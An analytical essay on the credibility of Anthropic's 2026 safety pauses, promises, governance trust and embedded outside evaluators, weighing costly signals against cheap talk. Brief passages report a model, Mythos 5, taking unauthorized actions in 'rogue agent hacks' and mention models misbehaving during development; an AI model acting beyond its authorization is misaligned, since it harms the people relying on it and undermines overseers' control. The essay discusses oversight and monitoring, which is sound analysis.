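On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a 10,000-word report warning that AI had begun to build itself and that people could lose oversight of it. The company wanted the world to have the option of pausing AI development, with a system that would let developers check on each other and stop together. Around the same time, it filed confidentially for an initial public offering. A confidential filing lets regulators review a company's documents before investors see them.

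The call had almost no downside for Anthropic because it didn't commit the company to pausing. It was *cheap talk*, a statement that has no direct consequences for the speaker whether it is true or false. Tham (2026), in *Is Anthropic hallucinating when it calls for an AI development break?*, observed that the call kept the company in the headlines. The evidence in the report was also good publicity, since the same figures that could alarm a regulator could encourage an investor to buy. Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's production code, and its success rate on open-ended tasks, such as diagnosing system crashes, had risen from 26% to 76% in six months.

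The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* called the message "pretty rich" from a company that had just announced a valuation of $965 billion. Tham reported similar doubts but thought it would be wrong to dismiss Anthropic's concerns because of them. Tham also expected nobody to act on the call, since AI training is easy to hide and whoever continues in secret will win.

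Within two weeks, the US government gave the warning some support by citing national security and ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had no shares in Anthropic to sell, so their alarm is harder to explain as marketing. But the order is not evidence of Anthropic's own restraint, because the company had no choice.

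### Incidents over the summer

In late July, Anthropic reported two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks and disclosed this around the start of September. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. A pause after an incident is weaker evidence of caution than one taken in advance, because even a company that cares only about its image has to respond once its models have misbehaved.

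In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Amodei, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and told them to keep their promises and stop. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause. Anthropic had replaced that commitment six months before the letter. The new policy may have removed the obligation, but Sanders still held the company to it.

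Mowshowitz also quotes Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who rejected the usual excuse that a company can't stop alone. Irving argued that the companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by continuing no matter what the other does, because if one company stopped, it would be easier for the others to stop too. Irving conceded that this depends on how dangerous the situation is, and Mowshowitz was not yet convinced that it was dangerous enough.

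### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's response

In early September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then backed him publicly. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under human control.

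Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing before the IPO. Axios accepted neither explanation, because prominent people had been giving similar odds for years. Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

The admission that Anthropic had no plan is harder to explain as marketing than the forecast of extinction, since investors don't usually want to hear that a company can't say how it will control a future version of its product. The admission also affects the credibility of Anthropic's assurances more than that of its warnings. A reader who believed Hubinger would have good reason to doubt any promise from Anthropic that it could handle superintelligence, but would believe its warnings more than before.

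Joe Benton, another former member of an Anthropic safety team, wrote on 11 September that he had left "to hold AI companies accountable" and that humanity might not survive the transition to superintelligence. He said many safety researchers at AI companies felt their employers were trapped, because less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, and they risked taking part in enormous harm if they continued.

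No experiment or survey described so far compares how much people believe employees who resign with how much they believe executives. Amodei's long defense of the company in October had about 800,000 views when Constantin reported on it, less than a hundredth of Coxon's total. That difference doesn't show whom people believed more, because a dramatic resignation would attract more attention than an executive's reply to a critic even if nobody believed either.

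A resigning employee may be more persuasive because he has stopped doing the work he condemns and has given up his job. Karpf, in his reply to Amodei's September essay, mentions seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. A chief executive who issues the same warning keeps his job and his shares. But a former employee may be disappointed or looking for a new career as a campaigner, and may still own shares.

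As an employee, Coxon could learn things about how carefully Anthropic works that no outsider could, but resigning didn't make him any better at forecasting extinction. Axios reports that his warning became far more explosive only when Hubinger endorsed it. The public may have responded less to Coxon's sacrifice than to learning that someone still in charge of safety work at the company agreed with him.

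### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his first essay on slowing down on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's post. He explained why he wanted a slowdown in 2026 when he had thought one pointless in 2023. He argued that the earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, just as nobody could learn human psychology by studying bacteria, but that the new models misbehaved in ways worth studying. He thought an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

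He proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whether or not anyone else did. The second depended on other companies and the US government, and the third on foreign governments, including China's. The essay therefore committed Anthropic to giving up some secrecy, but not to slowing its training or releases.

It also included an admission by Amodei that, although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, welcomed this because it separates the length of a report from its completeness. Jordan's experiments support this kind of admission, since it corrects an impression of completeness that the company's own long reports could have created.

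Karpf believed that Amodei was sincere but that his fear came second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also argued that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic. For instance, if the government made all companies run the tests that Anthropic already ran, its rivals would have to change more than it would. He added that Anthropic could revise any of the proposals once they got in its way.

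The objection to Anthropic going public is strong, because a delay would have been expensive and easy for outsiders to see. But Amodei can answer that if a careful company has to stay near the front to influence the others, it needs money for chips and staff, which an IPO can raise. Postponing the share sale would not have made any model safer by itself. The better argument for postponing is that new shareholders would expect growth, which could make it harder for the company to slow down later. So the IPO shows that Amodei thought the danger was a reason to raise more money, which was also in his interest, rather than that he was unafraid.

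His rivals reacted quickly. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would also commit to one of the proposals, the embedded evaluators, and would "have more to share soon", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). People could later check whether OpenAI kept that promise. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has a large AI business, wrote that "Dario is right" but made no commitment.

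Altman's reply is some evidence for what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to keep up. It also weakens Karpf's claim that the proposals would benefit only Anthropic, unless OpenAI expected the evaluators to burden it very little. But the essay was about slowing training, and neither company responded by offering to slow its own.

### Amodei's list of sacrifices

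In October, a backlash followed the leak of an Anthropic AI safety bill. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

Amodei cited the delay of Mythos, the company's safeguards against biological weapons, and its role in SB 53, California's AI safety law. He said the safeguards were strict enough that biologists joked about them and competitors used them as a selling point against Anthropic. He said he was proud of this record but conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

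A list of sacrifices is more useful than a statement of values, because readers can check parts of it. They can look up when Anthropic released Mythos, and biologists know whether Claude refuses their questions. But Amodei chose the nine decisions, so the list can't show how often Anthropic faced a similar choice and chose revenue. That would require a list of every decision in which safety and revenue conflicted, which only Anthropic could compile.

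Amodei had made a broader concession two months earlier. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that Amodei considered this failure to deliver the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own.

### Going public

Anthropic filed publicly for its IPO on 26 October. In the prospectus, it disclosed that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported this on 19 November. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and hurt its revenue.

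A company has mixed motives for writing such a warning. It protects itself against shareholders who might later complain that they weren't told. But it also tells prospective investors that safety may make their investment less profitable, which is less convenient than telling readers of an essay.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest IPO on record raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Earlier that month, the company had released the more capable models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It therefore had new products on sale and a large amount of new money when it announced its next act of restraint, a delay in training its latest model.

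### The measures of 30 November

Amodei announced three measures in a second essay, less than two weeks after the IPO. Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until, as Eadicicco reported, its safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into making future models more capable. The wait does not apply to other internal uses, such as safety research.

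The six-week delay was meant to give Anthropic time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to other work, including alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It kept selling its existing models. Amodei wrote that the company might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

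The prospectus had apparently already disclosed the training delay, so investors mostly learned the date, the explanation and the other two measures. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed this from Reuters and noted that the price had dipped below the IPO price of $83 only a week before. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company. At that valuation, an 8% rise is worth about $80 billion, almost as much as the IPO raised.

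If investors had thought the measures would badly damage the business, the share price should have fallen. Instead it rose, which makes it harder to call the measures a costly signal, because a company that cared only about its share price might have been glad to announce them. But this was one morning's trading in a very new stock. The price had already recovered by about a tenth from its low before the announcement, so part of the rise may have had nothing to do with safety.

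### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the effect of delaying pretraining by six weeks and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this estimate is probably slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the better ones when training begins.

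The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it while AI took over AI research, though Amodei described it only as an experiment. He also proposed a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how long each wait would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock used a model from Lifland's group to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

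| Wait before using each new model for capabilities research | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the waits achieve so little because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Even the longer wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of how AI progress speeds up, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland cautions that the estimates for the longer wait are very uncertain.

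Anthropic's rapid progress makes a short delay look even smaller. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cited an estimate by the research organization METR that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a company could stop all work for six weeks out of twelve and still advance as far as it used to in twelve weeks, and Anthropic stopped much less than that.

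Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead, while the forecasters were comparing it with the time until dangerous capabilities arrive. The two judgments are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic's research continues so smoothly that those capabilities arrive only days later, the company may not fall far behind its rivals either. It would lose some sales because its next model would come out later, but the delay would be both weaker protection and a smaller sacrifice than its length suggests.

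Counting days also leaves out Anthropic's stated purpose. If the company uses the six weeks to make its model weights much harder to steal, the public benefits even if the next model is just as capable and arrives almost as soon. Outsiders can't judge that benefit until Anthropic shows what it fixed.

### Why restraint convinced some people

According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the announcement came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Some of these advocates were pleased. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter RogerDearnaley listed the transfer of researchers and the work on security as "costly actions". RogerDearnaley also defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, supposing that AI would have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic developed it and 60%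 if its rivals did.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked how anyone could tell that the delay was real. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that faking a delay after such a public announcement would be outrageous enough for an employee to expose it. His argument is reasonable, since Anthropic's employees had shown that year that they would criticize the company in public. But they might not be outraged enough to speak up if Anthropic had only stretched the truth by calling an ordinary gap between training runs a pause.

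Other critics' objections did not depend on doubting the announcement. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judged that Amodei was offering to slow to 85. Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude would lead to an AI beyond anyone's control, and that all progress would stop during each 14-day wait. The waits would then add up to 84 days. That is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate, so Häggström's assumptions were generous to Anthropic, but Häggström still found the offer hopelessly inadequate.

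Häggström objected most to Amodei wanting the law to require 60 to 90 days while being willing to adopt only 14 on his own. Anthropic's February policy similarly separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks everyone should do. To Häggström, a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. RogerDearnaley compared Anthropic with its rivals, while Häggström compared it with what the danger seemed to require, so they could disagree about the company even if they agreed on every fact of the announcement.

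Lifland called the second essay a step in the right direction but wanted the companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and the United States to seek an international deal. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei that federal law should let states pass stricter laws and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Those policies would burden Anthropic as well as its competitors, which counts against Karpf's view that Amodei favors only rules that give his company an advantage. Mowshowitz still thought the standard Anthropic was racing toward was far too low.

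Amodei had answered this sort of criticism in advance. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As an example of the Race to the Top, he said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in the practices. He said the term didn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else built the unsafe kind. He conceded in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz pointed out that this weakens his case for staying ahead.

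Some of these reactions could have been predicted from the experiments. Anthropic's critics complained most about the mixture of safety talk and faster models, as Yue's results suggest they would. The advisers in Effron and Miller's experiments gained extra standing by suffering. That standing was hard for Anthropic to claim, because it had given up some sales but ended the year with $81 billion from new shareholders.

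Other results point the opposite way. If people judged AI companies as they judged Attari's partly reformed climate scientist, six weeks of restraint would help Anthropic about as much as a much longer pause. Häggström and Lifland clearly didn't judge it that way, because they calculate what a delay achieves. Few participants in an online survey would calculate what a scientist's light bulbs achieve. The wider public may have been more impressed, but polls from earlier in the year can't show that.

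Barden's order effect should also have helped Anthropic, which released its models first and held back afterwards. But Anthropic had already held back twice in 2026. It released Mythos in June after withholding it, and released stronger models in November after its summer pause, so critics had reason to expect the latest stop to end the same way.

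## Promises that are costly to break

Anthropic could end each of its 2026 pauses at any time, so outsiders could learn little about what the company would do next time from any one of them. A promise covers the future, but it is convincing only if the company would lose something by breaking it.

### Why cheap talk fails

Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge both want to avoid a collision, so when one waves the other across, the other can safely go. But a used-car seller wants a high price and the buyer wants a low one. If buyers paid $1,000 more for any car whose seller called it reliable, every seller would make that claim, and buyers would learn to ignore it.

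Suppose sellers can offer a one-year warranty. Repairs would cost the seller about $100 for a good car and $2,000 for a bad one. If a warranty raises the price by $1,000, it is worth offering on a good car but not on a bad one, so buyers can tell the two apart. Expense alone wouldn't let buyers do this. If a $500 paint job raised the price of any car by $1,000, sellers would paint good and bad cars alike.

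A company that calls its model safe earns more if people believe it. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that a company's ethical declarations can't signal good intentions on their own, because such a signal would have to reliably accompany good behavior. Rosenstock suggests asking how hard a signal is to fake, but warns that a costly signal may make a company uncompetitive.

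### When a self-interested company keeps its word

A company that cares only about profit keeps a promise when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose a company could make an extra $500 million by skipping safety tests it had promised to run, and would lose $2 billion if anyone found out. It would run the tests only if the chance of detection were above 25%. At 20%, for example, the expected penalty is $400 million, which is less than the gain from skipping them.

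The chance of detection has to include every step that leads to a penalty. If outsiders have a 60% chance of discovering the breach and then a 40% chance of penalizing the company, the combined chance is 24%, which is too low for the promise to be credible. Even 40% may be optimistic when the only penalty is a damaged reputation, since customers of innovative companies hardly seem to react to broken environmental promises.

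The sums in this example are also small for a leading AI company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $500 million is less than three days' revenue. A $2 billion penalty wouldn't deter a company that would gain $5 billion by breaking a promise, even if it were certain to be caught.

A sincere company might keep a promise that it could break without penalty. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is sincere, so a promise reassures them most when they would expect even an insincere company to keep it.

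### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report, applies these ideas to AI. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mainly for governments that need to judge one another's intentions. But one of its three case studies is about companies that release large language models. They distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the sender bears the cost and whether it can avoid it.

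| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Can it avoid or recover the cost? | Example from an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its promise | Publicly promising to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Signing a ten-year contract for outside checks on its models |
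| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, depending on what it does later | Developing models whose reasoning people can follow, which makes later safety checks cheaper |

Only tying hands and reducible costs give the company a reason to behave well later. Keeping its promises won't recover the money it spent on the testing facility, so outsiders can only ask what the spending reveals about its priorities. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. For instance, an executive may regard a three-month delay as ordinary product planning, while outsiders see it as a sacrifice.

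### Claude's late release and the dispute at OpenAI

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, about three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner presented this delay as a costly signal. They argued that Anthropic showed it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off among competitors by waiting until another company had a similarly capable product on the market.

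*Decoding Intentions* counted the revenue Anthropic lost by delaying Claude's release as an installment cost. The label fits loosely, because Anthropic could have ended the losses at any time by releasing Claude. The size of the sacrifice is also hard to judge. ChatGPT became by far the better-known chatbot, so the delay may have cost Anthropic an enormous business, but in the spring of 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to be so popular. The delay is evidence of Anthropic's priorities only if the company expected to lose revenue by waiting.

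Toner was also a member of OpenAI's board. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman had complained to her that the report seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. He told colleagues that the report could harm the company, which the Federal Trade Commission was then investigating, and that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the report as academic work.

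Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was probably right that the criticism carried weight. Readers have more reason to believe a board member who criticizes her own company than a rival who criticizes it. The report was therefore a fairly credible signal itself, although Altman had not chosen to send it.

On 17 November the board dismissed Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and did not mention the report, so the quarrel may have played only a small part. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and Toner gave up her board seat.

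### When breaking a promise could win everything

Penalties work badly if breaking a promise would make the promiser too powerful to punish. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for states, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper describes a *power shift problem*, in which an aggressive government could promise restraint, wait until it had overwhelming power, and then break its word. It also describes a *type shift problem*, in which a government means its promise but later changes its aims, perhaps because new leaders take over.

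In their analysis, sunk costs and installment costs can't distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one, because the aggressive state gains more from being trusted. Suppose a restrained state would pay up to $10 billion for that trust and an aggressive one up to $100 billion. The aggressive state would then match any payment the restrained state was willing to make.

Public trust can bring lighter regulation, which may benefit a company that plans to cut corners more than one that would follow strict rules anyway. A large safety budget is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, since the less sincere company may have more reason to spend money on winning that trust.

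The comparison has limits because a company still answers to a government that can fine it or shut it down. Patell and Guest also think that partial reassurance can be enough when adversaries doubt that such overwhelming power is possible. But the leading AI companies say they may build systems far more capable than people, and a company that expected to control one might not care much about losing $2 billion.

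Companies also change their aims. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, it was a small research company with nothing on sale. Even if the delay was good evidence of its aims then, it may have been a poor guide to its aims in 2024, when it released Claude 3.

Patell and Guest consider a more drastic solution, the *foreclosure guarantee*, which makes it impossible to break a promise rather than leaving whoever breaks it worse off. A state could, for example, build only AI systems that lack certain dangerous abilities. But it would have to prove that it had no other systems hidden, and a company that promised not to build a dangerous model would have the same difficulty.

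### Promises a company can make alone

In 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. A company that breaks such a pledge risks only its reputation, and the pledge gets harder to keep as the company grows. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Those contracts make it harder to pause, because Anthropic has to keep selling better models to pay for the computers.

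A pledge that depends on what rivals do is easier to keep, but the wording of the condition matters. If a company promises to pause unless a rival carries on, some rival will nearly always give it an excuse to continue. A promise to pause once its four main rivals agree to do the same is an offer to them, and any rival that refuses may have to explain why. Rosenstock describes a situation in which even well-meaning companies can't afford to adopt better practices alone, and suggests that signalling a willingness to cooperate could help them do so together.

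A company that offers to slow down if all its rivals do gives up nothing until the last rival accepts. It could make the offer more credible by signing a contract that takes effect automatically once the others sign. It would first have to make sure that the contract was legal, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. Anthropic's share-sale filing doesn't commit it to such a contract. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators regardless of what other companies do, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

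A company could also put money at risk, which is the closest equivalent to the car seller's warranty. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could place assets in *escrow*, where a third party holds them, and forfeit them if it broke its promise. An AI company could deposit $2 billion for five years and let an independent panel decide whether it had released any model without the promised tests. An honest company would get its deposit back and lose only what it could have earned by investing it elsewhere, perhaps $100 million a year, while a company that planned to break its promise would expect to lose much more.

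No leading AI company appears to have made such a deposit. The promise would have to be precise enough for a panel to judge, and the panel would need enough access to discover a breach. The deposit would also have to be very large, since $2 billion is only about 1.5% of the money Anthropic had in October. Founders who plan to give away most of their wealth might not mind forfeiting a deposit to charity. Losing it to a competitor would hurt more and would give the competitor a reason to look for breaches, but it would also encourage false accusations.

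These devices are all meant to make a company lose more if it breaks a promise. A company can instead give the decision to people who would gain nothing from breaking it.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has tried to make its promises costly to break through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic set up the trust, the trustees' power to choose directors was due to grow gradually, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes how the votes are divided among several groups.

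| Group | Voting power |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders | The other 49.9%, which the founders share in through their ordinary shares |
| Employees, excluding the founders | A vote on certain limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none |

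Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that under this structure they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Lichtenberg (2026) describes one exception in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their 50.1% of the votes, those votes are split in the same way as the public's. Otherwise, shareholders who object to an expensive delay can sell their shares but can't vote the delay down.

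The founders are much freer. The trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose directors who would overrule Dario Amodei or even dismiss him, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the IPO price of $83 a share, set the following month, these were worth roughly $20 billion. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

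Anthropic's employees might use their votes to protect safety, since some of them have criticized the company in public. But OpenAI's employees, who had no formal vote, took the opposite side in 2023. The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, then gave way when the staff threatened to leave.

The trust's majority hasn't always existed, either. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 trust-appointed directors held only three of the board's seven seats, because the trust had not filled its fourth seat since a director resigned in May. The two Amodeis and an investors' representative held the other three. If the two sides had disagreed, the chief executive would normally have broken the tie.

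Outsiders have also struggled to learn how anyone could change the trust itself, which they need to know to judge how strong a restraint it is. In 2023 Anthropic described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. loops found that converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, and inferred that the means of dissolving the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed.

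The filing partly addresses the type shift problem. The founders' special vote lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower. The trust's power has no end date, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In October its four members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

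The trust doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will keep any particular promise. It chooses directors, who must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI. A director could sincerely believe that a fast release serves all three. The trust was already in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

### Rules for changing a promise

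According to KSL, Anthropic said in the filing that some of its arrangements were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Wanting that flexibility is reasonable, but it creates the main difficulty with every device described above, which is that a promise strict enough to convince people may be unwise to keep when the facts change.

A penalty for breaking a promise can deter a company even when breaking it would prevent harm. For example, a company might deposit $2 billion against a promise never to release a model that can find unknown security flaws. If attackers get an equally capable model from someone else a year later, hospitals will need one to find their own flaws first. The company must then either leave the hospitals exposed or release its model and lose the deposit. But if it may release the model whenever it decides that circumstances have changed, the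 promise hardly restrains it. Patell and Guest raise an extreme version of the problem when they warn that a technique for making an AI system's principles permanent could also lock in badly chosen ones.

A company therefore needs a way to change its promises that works only when it has a good reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere company loosens a promise 10% of the time, always with a good reason. An insincere company loosens it 90% of the time, 10% with a good reason and 80% without. Someone who was 50% sure that a company was sincere, and who can't tell whether its reason is good, should be 10% sure after it loosens the promise.

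Now suppose the company needs an outside body's permission to change its promise, and that body approves 80% of well-founded requests and 20% of others. The sincere company wins approval 8% of the time and the insincere one 24% of the time. After an approved change, the listener should still be only 25% sure that the company is sincere, but even an insincere company now keeps its promise about three quarters of the time, up from a tenth.

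Notice periods are a simpler protection. Anthropic promised in 2023 to publish revisions before acting on them, but it set no minimum notice, so a single day would have been enough. If it had been required to give the public six months' notice when it replaced its threshold for automated research in February 2026, the old threshold would have applied until August. The notice period has to be longer than the usual time between models, or a company can announce a change when it starts training a model and be free of the old rule by the release. It should apply only when a company loosens a rule, so that a company that discovers a new danger can tighten its rules the same day.

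A duty to give reasons for breaking a promise is weaker, since any company can write a plausible explanation. The duty is stronger if the company says in advance which reasons would count, such as two outside laboratories finding that a test gives false alarms. OpenAI's 2025 conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival are a partial example, though OpenAI itself judges whether they are met. Nobody can list every good reason beforehand, so a company will want a general exception, which an insincere company would use to excuse breaking its promise.

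Requiring outside consent is the strictest rule, because the company that profits from the decision no longer makes it. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's scaling policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object to a change but not block it. Anthropic could give them a veto over any change that loosens a safeguard. The veto would still be limited, because the founders and employees can overrule the trust. The trustees might also be too cautious, since people would blame them for approving a change that led to an accident but would rarely thank them for approving one that led to a useful product.

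A company that doesn't want to give anyone a veto can make strict promises that expire. A one-year promise not to loosen a safeguard leaves less time for circumstances to change than a ten-year promise, and the company can decline to renew it without breaking its word. But the company could also let the promise lapse just before the safeguard became expensive, so it should have to announce several months ahead whether it will renew.

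## Outside inspection and legal liability

A deposit or a notice period deters a company from breaking a promise only if someone would notice the breach and could penalize the company for it. Inspectors make it more likely that someone notices, and laws can increase the penalties. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. By then, lawmakers in California and Europe had made some false safety statements punishable.

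Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on how closely they monitor it. *Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company, so they can study models during training and question the people who build them.

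### METR at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic acted on it within about a month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. METR can read that material and tell the public what it concludes.

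Anthropic cannot veto what the team's six members publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can make them redact certain sensitive findings.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR published this estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, including about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

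METR also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement sounded more certain than the company was, though it wasn't false. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered the difference without seeing both versions.

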